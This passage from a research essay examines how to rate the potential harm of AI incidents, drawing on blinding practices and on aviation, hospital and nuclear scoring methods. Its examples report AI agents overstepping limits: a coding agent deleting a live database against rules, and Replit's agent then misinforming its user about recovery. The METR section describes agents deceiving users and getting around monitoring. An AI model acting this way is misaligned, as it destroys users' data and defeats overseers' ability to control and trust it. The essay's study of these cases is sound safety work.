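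A trial that hid the outcome of medical care from one group of reviewers and showed it to another would address this question more directly, but none appears to have been published. Caplan and colleagues showed each reviewer one of two versions of the patient's injury. St Emlyn's' *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine* describes a later, similar survey in which 93 clinicians scored the care in three cases on a five-point scale after being randomly told that the patient had recovered or died. Neither experiment tested whether reviewers judge more accurately without knowing the outcome.

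### What AI incident coders hide now

In AI incident coding, the closest practice to rating events without knowing the outcome is the MIT tracker's use of two language model calls. The first lists the reported harms, and the second rates severity from that list alone. Mylius split the calls to keep press commentary out of the rating, but he gives no figure for how much this helped.

The list still includes how the incident ended, which is needed to rate realized harm. Using the same two calls to rate potential harm would give no protection against outcome bias.

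Press tone may also survive the split in a weaker form, because the model that writes the list has read the commentary and decides which harms to include and how to word them. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes the same weakness in medicine. A researcher who knows the treatment may overstate or understate parts of an adverse event when describing it. A blinded committee then works from a description that may be slanted, so the material needs protection from bias as well as the rater.

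Other projects have hidden previous ratings instead of endings. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of AI failures that monitoring missed, an engineer at Meta classified 20 incidents without seeing the author's labels, and the two agreed on all 20. In two of the cases, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both raters classified the event by its consequence, legal liability, rather than its mechanism, hallucination. If someone had caught the fabrications before they caused trouble, the same failure might have been classified differently. Hiding the author's labels could not prevent this, because both raters knew the consequence.

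Blinding can also fail without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues found that a language model agreed perfectly with one of their human raters on chatbot incidents, and no other pair of raters came close. They suspected that labels had leaked during rating and did not rely on that result.

### Redacting one report

Coders rating an incident's potential harm should see a redacted file that ends at the moment the agent acted. They should see what people learned or did afterwards only once they have given their rating.

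| What the full record contains | Blind file | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: "Rogue AI wipes out parcel firm's records" | Cut | Gives the ending and a verdict |
| The company gave a coding agent an account that could delete any database | Keep | Describes the agent's power at the time |
| An engineer asked the agent to free disk space, and company rules barred changes to live data | Keep | Needed to judge conduct |
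| The agent sent a command to delete the live database, with the records of 40,000 customers | Keep | Shows what was at stake |
| The company made nightly backups but had not tested one for a year | Keep | Describes a barrier as it then stood |
| The backups turned out to be unreadable | Hold back | Staff learned this only by trying to restore the data |
| 12,000 customers lost parcels or refunds | Hold back | Counts the victims |
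| The company apologised and withdrew the agent | Hold back | Depends on the ending and the publicity |
| The database lists 57 articles | Cut | Measures attention |

The number of people at risk stays, while the number harmed goes. The blind file would then read:

> A parcel company gave a coding agent an account that could delete any of the company's databases. Company rules barred agents from changing live data. An engineer asked the agent to free disk space, and the agent sent a command to delete the live database, which held the records of 40,000 customers. The company made backups every night and had last tested one a year earlier. It is unknown whether anyone was watching the agent's commands.

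The redactor also has to replace verbs that reveal the result, such as "wiped out", with ones that don't, such as "sent a command to delete". A coder can't work directly from the tracker's existing data because, as Giudici and colleagues describe the export, each row contains an incident's title, summary, alleged victims and number of people affected alongside its 30 severity scores.

For a chatbot output, the file would contain the user's question, the answer and whether the system gave it privately or posted it publicly. Coders would not see the view count, the headlines or the company's apology until they had rated the event. The file has to quote the answer word for word, because its severity depends on what it says.

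### How the ending leaks back

Even a careful redaction leaves clues to the outcome. In the parcel company's file, the mention of untested backups suggests that they failed, because a journalist would be unlikely to ask about backups if an engineer had cancelled the command. A redactor can weaken this clue by answering the same questions about every event, in the same order, and writing "unknown" where the reports have no answer.

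Researchers can test whether redactors accidentally reveal how events ended. They would invent 40 events, write one version of each in which the harm was stopped and one in which it happened, and choose one version of each at random for redaction. Readers would then guess the endings from the redacted files. The facts before the ending are identical in both versions, so only the redactor's choices could reveal it. A reader guessing at random would get 26 or more right about 4 percent of the time, so a score that high would be good evidence that the redacted files reveal the endings.

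The fact that an event was recorded is another clue to how it ended. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 87 of the 92 safety failures had done real harm. A coder who knows that a file comes from such a source can guess the ending with 95 percent accuracy before reading it. Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they receive a single suspect's print. One remedy is an evidence line-up, which places that print among others that serve as foils. An incident project could likewise add invented events that ended harmlessly. Adding 82 of them to those 92 records would reduce the share of harmful endings to half but nearly double the work.

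Outcomes are hardest to hide in famous cases. Many coders would recognise Replit's deleted database from the code freeze alone, or Google's AI search advice about putting glue on pizza from the words "glue" and "pizza". Changing names and incidental numbers helps with less famous events. For famous ones, a project can ask coders after they rate whether they recognised the case, and separately analyse the ratings from those who did.

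Language models may recognise far more cases than people do, because their training data can include the press coverage. No published study appears to have tested whether models recognise redacted AI incidents. Telling raters to set aside prior knowledge, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative told its reviewers, does not blind them to the outcome. It is safer to use a model whose training data end before the event and that cannot search the web. That rules out the newest models for old incidents, so a project would have to use a less capable model for them.

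### Potential harm first, realized harm after disclosure

Permanent redaction would make it impossible to rate realized harm, which most users of a database want to know. Sequential disclosure avoids this problem if the coder works in the following order:

1. The coder reads the blind file, then rates potential harm and the system's conduct.
2. The coder writes down how each possible ending would change the estimates for the barriers.
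3. The project locks these answers and records the time.
4. The coder learns the ending and the number of victims, then rates realized harm.
5. If the ending calls for a new estimate of potential harm, the coder enters it in a separate field with a reason, and the locked rating stays in the database.

The second step borrows from *Blinded interpretation of study results can feasibly and effectively diminish interpretation bias* (2014), in which researchers saw their trial's results without knowing which group had received the treatment. Before finding out, they wrote one interpretation for each possibility. This step lets incident coders use the outcome as evidence but makes them decide in advance how much weight to give it.

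The coding agent from the start can illustrate this. The chances of cancellation, restoration and permanent loss were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gave an expected severity of 1.6. Once the command runs, the backups therefore fail 1 time in 4. Suppose the coder describes that chance with Beta(1, 3). A failed restoration would raise it to 2 in 5, and a successful one would lower it to 1 in 5. Leaving aside what the event shows about the engineer, expected severity becomes:

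- after a permanent loss, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4) = 1.72;
- after a restoration, 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4) = 1.56.

The coder with hindsight bias in the earlier example went from 1.6 to 2.8 after the loss. If the coder had committed in writing to 1.72, that jump would stand out, and the coder would have to justify it. A coder who knew less about the backups beforehand could reasonably commit to a larger change.

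The work involved in blinding is a serious objection to it. Pitre and colleagues note that blinding takes significant resources and complicates trials. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites estimates that unblinded assessment exaggerates effects by 27 to 68 percent, yet reports that trials without full blinding rarely use blinded assessment. Redaction alone would take 800 hours if a person needed 30 minutes for each of the tracker's 1,600 incidents.

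A language model could prepare the files much faster, though somebody would have to check its redactions for leaks. A project could also redact only a random sample. By the earlier calculation, 64 ratings with the ending and 64 without are enough to detect an average shift of half a point. Redacting 64 files would take 32 hours, and one coder could then rate each file with its ending and another without it. If the two sets of ratings barely differed, the project could reasonably skip redacting the remaining files, which would take another 768 hours.

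## Do structured judgment methods give better ratings of potential harm?

Structured judgment methods replace one broad question ("how serious was this?") with several narrower ones. Unlike blinding, which controls what coders know, these methods control how coders get from the facts to a score. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear regulators have long used them to score events in which nobody was harmed. The methods differ in how much the outcome can affect the score.

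### Aviation: the accident that could have followed

If a maintenance error weakens an airliner's brakes and the aircraft blows a few tyres on landing, a rater could base the severity on the blown tyres or on what could have happened, such as a slide off the runway with some injuries or a crash that killed everyone on board. Nisula (2010), in slides on aviation risk assessment, separates the actual outcome from the potential ones and argues that the potential accidents matter most, because they are what everyone wants to prevent.

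Event Risk Classification (ERC), developed by an aviation working group called ARMS, builds on this distinction. According to ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a presentation from the UN's civil aviation agency, the rater answers two questions:

- If the event had escalated into an accident, how severe would the most credible accident have been?
- How effective were the barriers that remained between the event and that accident?

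The answers pick out a cell in a matrix:

| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) sorts the 13 values into green, yellow and red bands, and a high value may call for urgent follow-up. An airline can also add up the values over a period to see whether its risk is rising.

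If the barriers that remained after the brake failure were "limited", the landing scores 4 when the rater imagines minor damage, 21 for a major accident and 102 for a catastrophic one. The rater's choice of accident can therefore change the score 25-fold, while moving one column to the right multiplies it by between two and five.

Event Risk Classification (ERC) needs a barrier model, a list of what normally stops each kind of event from becoming an accident. Airlines have such lists, but AI incident databases would have to write their own. ICAO also notes that ERC treats accidents as simple chains of events, that nobody has reviewed the process since 2010, and that the working group that developed it no longer meets. Its designers intended it only for aviation.

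### Hospitals: one mistake, two rules

Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) give each event a Safety Assessment Code from 1 (lowest risk) to 3 (highest). Staff combine the event's severity with how often such events are likely to happen at their hospital. The scores come from the National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*:

| Expected frequency | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
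|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: may happen several times a year | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional: several times in 1 to 2 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon: sometime in 2 to 5 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote: sometime in 5 to 30 years | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Staff base the severity of an event that harmed a patient on the patient's actual condition, and the severity of a close call on the most likely "worst case". As a result, an error that reaches the patient can score lower than the same error caught beforehand. For example, if a nurse notices a tenfold overdose before giving it, the likely worst case is death, which is catastrophic, so the event scores 3. If the nurse gives the overdose and the patient recovers after two extra nights in hospital, the severity is moderate and the event usually scores 1.

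New Zealand hospitals had the same pair of rules in the Health Quality and Safety Commission's *SAC Matrix* (2012), although they could choose to report incidents with a high potential rating to the central repository. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient-safety agency, adapted the VA's matrix and avoids the problem by telling staff to use the more severe of the actual and potential outcomes, which would give both overdoses a score of 3.

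An AI incident database that copied the VA's rules would have the same problem with the coding agent that tries to delete a production database. Coders would rate the loss of the data if an engineer cancelled the command, but an afternoon of repair work if the command ran and the company restored the data from backups.

### Nuclear power: the probability of an accident that did not happen

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates how likely an event was to end in damage to the reactor core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process:

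1. A contractor screens the event reports that plant operators must submit, and about 85 percent drop out.
2. An analyst reviews the rest and can clear an event with a simple calculation.
3. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts the NRC's existing risk model of the plant to match what happened.
4. The analyst first estimates the risk without giving the crew any credit for recovering from serious failures, then considers what the crew could have done to restore or repair equipment.
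5. A second analyst and a manager check the result, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment if the event counts as a precursor.

If something set off a possible accident, such as a loss of outside power, the analyst calculates the probability that core damage would have followed. If equipment was merely out of order, the analyst calculates how much this raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In general, an event is a precursor at 1 in 1,000,000, an "important" precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a "significant" one at 1 in 1,000. The threshold for precursors can be higher after a reactor shutdown, so that routine shutdowns don't count. For some equipment failures, the program uses the result of a separate NRC review, which NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* explains as a colour code:

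| Colour | Probability of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | 1 in 10,000 or higher |

An event that ends harmlessly can still get a high score. In 1994, operators at the Wolf Creek plant accidentally drained 9,200 gallons of reactor coolant into a storage tank. They diagnosed the problem immediately and closed a valve, and the coolant warmed by only 7 degrees Fahrenheit. The NRC put the probability of core damage at 3 in 1,000. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant had a cracked and degraded reactor vessel head and other faults, which the NRC scored at 6 in 1,000.

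An earlier fire at the Browns Ferry plant came much closer to damaging the reactor core, but workers saved the reactor with improvised repairs. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC reported in 1982 that another fire disabling as much equipment would have a 39 percent chance of causing core damage.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which governments use to explain events to the public, relies on counting barriers. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Raters assess an event's harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the facility, and effect on "defence in depth", the layers of protection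 that stop a fault from becoming an accident. The event receives the highest of the three ratings.

To rate defence in depth, raters first ask how bad an accident could be if every relevant protection failed. The answer limits the rating:

| Worst accident the activity could cause | Highest rating for an event without consequences |
|---|---|
| Level 5 or above | 3 |
| Level 3 or 4 | 2 |
| Level 1 or 2 | 1 |

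For most facilities other than operating reactors, raters then count the independent safety layers that remained. A layer should fail no more than about once in 100 demands. Two warning signals that pass through the same interlock count as one layer. Surveillance counts only if somebody can act on what it shows. Raters can raise the rating by one level for problems such as poor procedures or a weak safety culture, but can't go above the limit.

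One of the manual's examples shows how the scale treats a successful evacuation. An accident at a power station releases radioactive material, and police evacuate everyone within two kilometres. Nobody receives a dose above 1 millisievert, which is far too small to count on the scale by itself, but the event is still a Level 4 accident because of the amount released.

In another example, ice blocks a power station's water intake, and one reactor runs for about an hour without its on-site electricity supply. The event has no consequences but is rated Level 3, partly because a failure of the outside power supply was likely. The IAEA adds that one did happen shortly afterwards. That remark may show some hindsight bias, though the failure is also evidence that the grid was in trouble that day.

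### Which failures count as given

The NRC and ERC score how close an event came to an accident, rather than scoring it from its beginning, so a barrier that failed counts as a failure. The NRC's calculation still assigns some chance of failure to a barrier that held. This approach protects against the complacency that follows a near miss, but it also makes the score depend on how far the event went.

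In the database example, the engineer misses the command with probability 0.4, and the backups fail with probability 0.25. A coder could calculate the chance of permanent loss in two ways:

| Ending | From the moment the agent sends the command | With observed failures treated as certain |
|---|---|---|
| (a) engineer cancels | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| (b) backups restore the data | 0.10 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
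| (c) data lost | 0.10 | 1 |

The right-hand column helps a company decide which event to investigate first. It doesn't measure how dangerous it was to let the agent send that command, because it rises when an engineer happens to be out of the room. An AI incident database therefore has to state the moment from which coders should count barriers. Otherwise, coders could apply the method correctly and still disagree.

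This difference also affects which later discoveries coders may use. NRC analysts include faults that staff discover only after the event, such as a backup pump that fails a test 20 days later and must have been broken all along. That is legitimate in a rating of potential harm because the fault existed during the event, but it would be unfair in a rating of conduct if nobody could have known about it.

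### How reliable the methods are

ICAO claims that ERC is far less subjective than an ordinary risk matrix because raters don't have to guess how likely the event was and experts judge the barriers. ICAO bases this claim on the method's design, and its guidance doesn't report how often two raters choose the same cell. ICAO concedes in a presentation that judging barriers remains partly subjective. The Betsy Lehman Center calls probability the most subjective part of the VA's code.

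Staff could agree on the VA's final score and still disagree about the event, because a coarse scale can improve agreement by discarding information that people disagree about. If two people choose the same severity, their scores differ only when just one of them rates the event "frequent" and the severity is major or moderate. Otherwise they reach the same score, even if one expects the event twice a year and the other once in 20 years.

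Researchers have measured agreement in structured reviews of hospital deaths, in which doctors read a patient's records and answer set questions about the care and whether the death was preventable. Rating preventability is like rating potential harm, except that reviewers must imagine a better outcome instead of a worse one. In *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001), 14 trained physicians carried out 383 reviews of 111 deaths at VA hospitals. The reliability of their preventability ratings was 0.34 for two reviewers, where 1 is perfect. That is close to the 0.31 in the MIT pilot study of AI incident severity, though the two studies used different statistics.

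The wording of the question mattered even more. Reviewers rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable by optimal care, and 6.0 percent as probably or definitely preventable. After also asking for probabilities and accounting for how long the patients would otherwise have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that optimal care would have given only 0.5 percent of them three more months of life in good cognitive health. A form that asks whether a disaster was "possible" is likely to produce similarly high numbers.

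None of these figures measures outcome bias, because every reviewer knew the patient had died. Neither ICAO's guidance nor the VA's instructions report an experiment that varied an event's outcome. These methods may well reduce the bias, but the main reason to think so is how they work.

In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, irrelevant details swayed people who had used a checklist. This suggests that structured methods may do little to reduce bias if raters can freely adjust the result. A database could reduce this problem by calculating the score from the coder's answers and requiring a written reason for any change.

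### Imagining a different ending

A remedy that takes less effort is to ask judges to explain how an event could have ended differently. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, found that results of scientific studies seemed less surprising to people who already knew them. Asking people to consider how the studies could have turned out differently reduced this effect.

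The technique has also worked with specialists. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct and then estimated the probability they would have given each diagnosis without knowing this. Fewer of them showed hindsight bias if they first had to give one reason why each diagnosis might be correct.

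Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that asking people for many alternative endings to an event can increase hindsight bias. It is hard to think of ten ways an event could have ended differently, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual ending was inevitable. An incident form should therefore ask for only one or two alternatives.

These studies tested hindsight bias, so they don't show that the exercise would stop a coder from judging an agent more harshly because the data are gone. The experiments also used human judges, and asking for several estimates increased the shift in one of the language models Jhang tested.

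### METR's tiers for agent incidents

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, has a rating scheme designed for AI agents. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for a report on February and March 2026 and has updated the collection since. It rates each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions).

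Each rating has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. The damage does not affect the rating, so an agent that hides its actions from a monitor receives the same deception rating whether it loses a company's data or achieves nothing.

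After METR places an incident in a tier, Claude Opus 4.7 scores its position within the tier. The model bases overreach scores on how hard it would have been for a human to do the same, and deception scores on how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents.

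That conclusion applies only to incidents that somebody caught. An agent that erased the evidence of its behaviour would probably not appear in the collection, so the absence of such cases is weak evidence that they don't happen. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

The sources also limit what the ratings can show:

| Source | Incidents |
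|---|---|
| METR's own tests of AI models | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR chose its own 18 cases because they seemed the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated. The typical rating in the collection is therefore weak evidence of how agents typically behave. METR notes that companies often gave very little information about the published cases, which makes grading them harder.

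Another problem is that the language model used as grader apparently graded its own behaviour, since seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7. It can't move an incident to another tier, which limits the effect of any leniency, but comparisons within a tier depend on its judgment.

Knowing the outcome could still influence METR's ratings. A rater who knows that somebody caught an agent may overestimate how easy it was to catch. The outcome also affects what the agent had a chance to do. After Replit's agent deleted the database, it misinformed its user about recovering the data. If somebody had cancelled the deletion command, the agent might have had no reason to lie, and its deception rating would have been lower.

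METR's tiers measure conduct, not potential harm. An agent that openly sends a forbidden command to delete the only copy of a company's records would receive a low deception rating, because it deceived nobody and anyone reading its log would notice the command. It might also receive only a modest rating for overreach, even though the company could lose all its records. A database that adopted the tiers would still need a separate rating for potential harm.

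### A short form for the database example

A form for potential harm can borrow ERC's two questions, the NRC's use of probabilities, and the IAEA's test of what counts as a barrier. The coder fills it in for the moment when the agent sends the command:

| Field | Entry for the database example |
|---|---|
| Credible worst outcome | Permanent loss of the customer records, severity 4 |
| Remaining barriers | An engineer who may notice the command; backups |
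| Strength of each barrier | The engineer misses 4 commands in 10; the backups fail 1 time in 4 |
| Confidence | Low for the engineer, medium for the backups |
| Realized harm, entered last | 1, 2 or 4, depending on the ending |

With the severities used earlier, the expected severity is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) = 1.6

The number is the same as before, but the coder has now written down how they got it. The form also settles the earlier disagreement between a coder who answers 4 and one who answers 1.6, because both can fill it in identically and a reader can see the worst outcome, its 10 percent chance and the expected severity.

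Without the form, suppose that a coder with hindsight bias lets the ending change the probabilities. The estimates for cancellation and permanent loss are the ones used earlier. After a restoration, suppose the coder puts the chances of cancellation, restoration and permanent loss at 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05:

| Ending | Realized harm | Potential harm without the form | Potential harm with the form |
|---|---|---|---|
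| (a) engineer cancels | 1 | 1.14 | 1.6 |
| (b) backups restore the data | 2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| (c) data lost | 4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The example assumes that the form works perfectly, which nobody has tested for AI incidents. A coder who knows that the data are gone could estimate that the engineer misses 8 commands in 10 and that the backups fail 5 times in 8. The chance of permanent loss would then be 0.5, and the formula would give 2.8 again. The form makes the bias visible, because the coder has to defend the claim that backups usually fail, but it does not remove the bias.

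Numbers set before the event protect better against outcome and hindsight bias. NRC analysts start from an existing risk model of the plant and must document any changes to it. An AI incident project could likewise publish default failure rates, such as 1 in 4 for untested backups, and let coders depart from them only for a reason found in the record. These defaults would be rough guesses today, but they would be the same whether the event was stopped or caused harm. Coders could also fill in the form from a file with the outcome removed.

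Neither barrier in the example would count as a safety layer under the IAEA's standard, because both fail far more often than once in 100 demands. The permission check described earlier, with an estimated failure rate of 0.009, would barely qualify.

The confidence field matters most when the record has few details. If it doesn't show how often anybody watches the agent's commands, the engineer might miss 11 in 12 of them, as in the earlier case where somebody watches the screen for two hours a day. The expected severity would then be 2.4. The coder should publish the range from 1.6 to 2.4 and mark it as low confidence, because a single number would look more certain than it is.

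### What counts as credible

The main objection to rating potential harm is that people can always imagine something worse. If a company loses customer records, for example, a coder could suppose that the company is a medical supplier, that a hospital will run out of a drug, and that patients will die. If coders may add such assumptions freely, nearly every event counts as a potential catastrophe, and the rating no longer separates dangerous events from trivial ones.

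Multiplying by a small probability does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, the expected cost of the command was 506,000 dollars. Suppose a coder adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a chain of events that costs 10 billion dollars. This adds 1 million dollars and nearly triples the total, although the coder has no evidence that the chance is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 10 million.

This objection has come up in aviation. Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons, points out that if ERC had raters consider the "worst credible" accident, every event would land in the top row of the matrix. Raters can nearly always trace some path from a fault to a crash. ERC has them consider the most credible accident instead. *Event Risk Scoring*, by the industrial risk consultancy DNV, similarly recommends building a "reasonably foreseeable" accident sequence before judging how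 close the event came to it.

Coders of AI incidents could apply these rules:

1. Limit the outcome to what the system could reach at the time. The IAEA limits ratings by the amount of radioactive material present, and a coding agent's permissions can set a similar limit. An agent with access to one test database can't plausibly shut down a power grid.
2. Let only the barriers against this event fail. A coder may assume that the engineer looks away and the backups don't work, but not that an unrelated cyberattack happens the same day.
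3. Support each step with the record or a precedent. In the Betsy Lehman Center's example, the potential severity of a patient's fall is catastrophic because similar falls have shown that they can kill.
4. Choose the most credible serious outcome, and record a worse one only as a comment.
5. Stop at an end point chosen in advance. The NRC calculates the chance of core damage and leaves any later deaths out of the score. A database could stop at the direct loss to the people whose data, money or safety the system put at risk.

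Under these rules, the credible worst outcome of the deletion command is the permanent loss of the records. The hospital story fails the third rule unless the record shows that the company supplies hospitals that depend on its database.

The rules also work for chatbot outputs that went viral. For the advice to put "non-toxic glue" on pizza, the credible worst outcome is that somebody follows it and feels ill, regardless of the press coverage. The main barrier is the user's common sense, which is probably strong here. For Gemini's message telling a student to die, the credible worst outcome is suicide, because people who are already suicidal do use chatbots, and some families have alleged that a chatbot encouraged a relative's suicide. The barriers are the reader's state of mind and the people nearby, and the coder usually knows nothing about either. The coder should therefore record a grave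 outcome with low confidence rather than a middling score.

Strict rules can make ratings too low. If coders need a precedent, they will underrate the first event of a new kind, and AI agents may well produce harms that nobody has seen before. Similarly, INES caps events without consequences at Level 3, so under the current manual a 39 percent chance of core damage could get the same rating as a much smaller one. A project can reduce both problems by recording the outcome and its probability in separate fields, and by letting coders flag an unprecedented event for review without raising its score.
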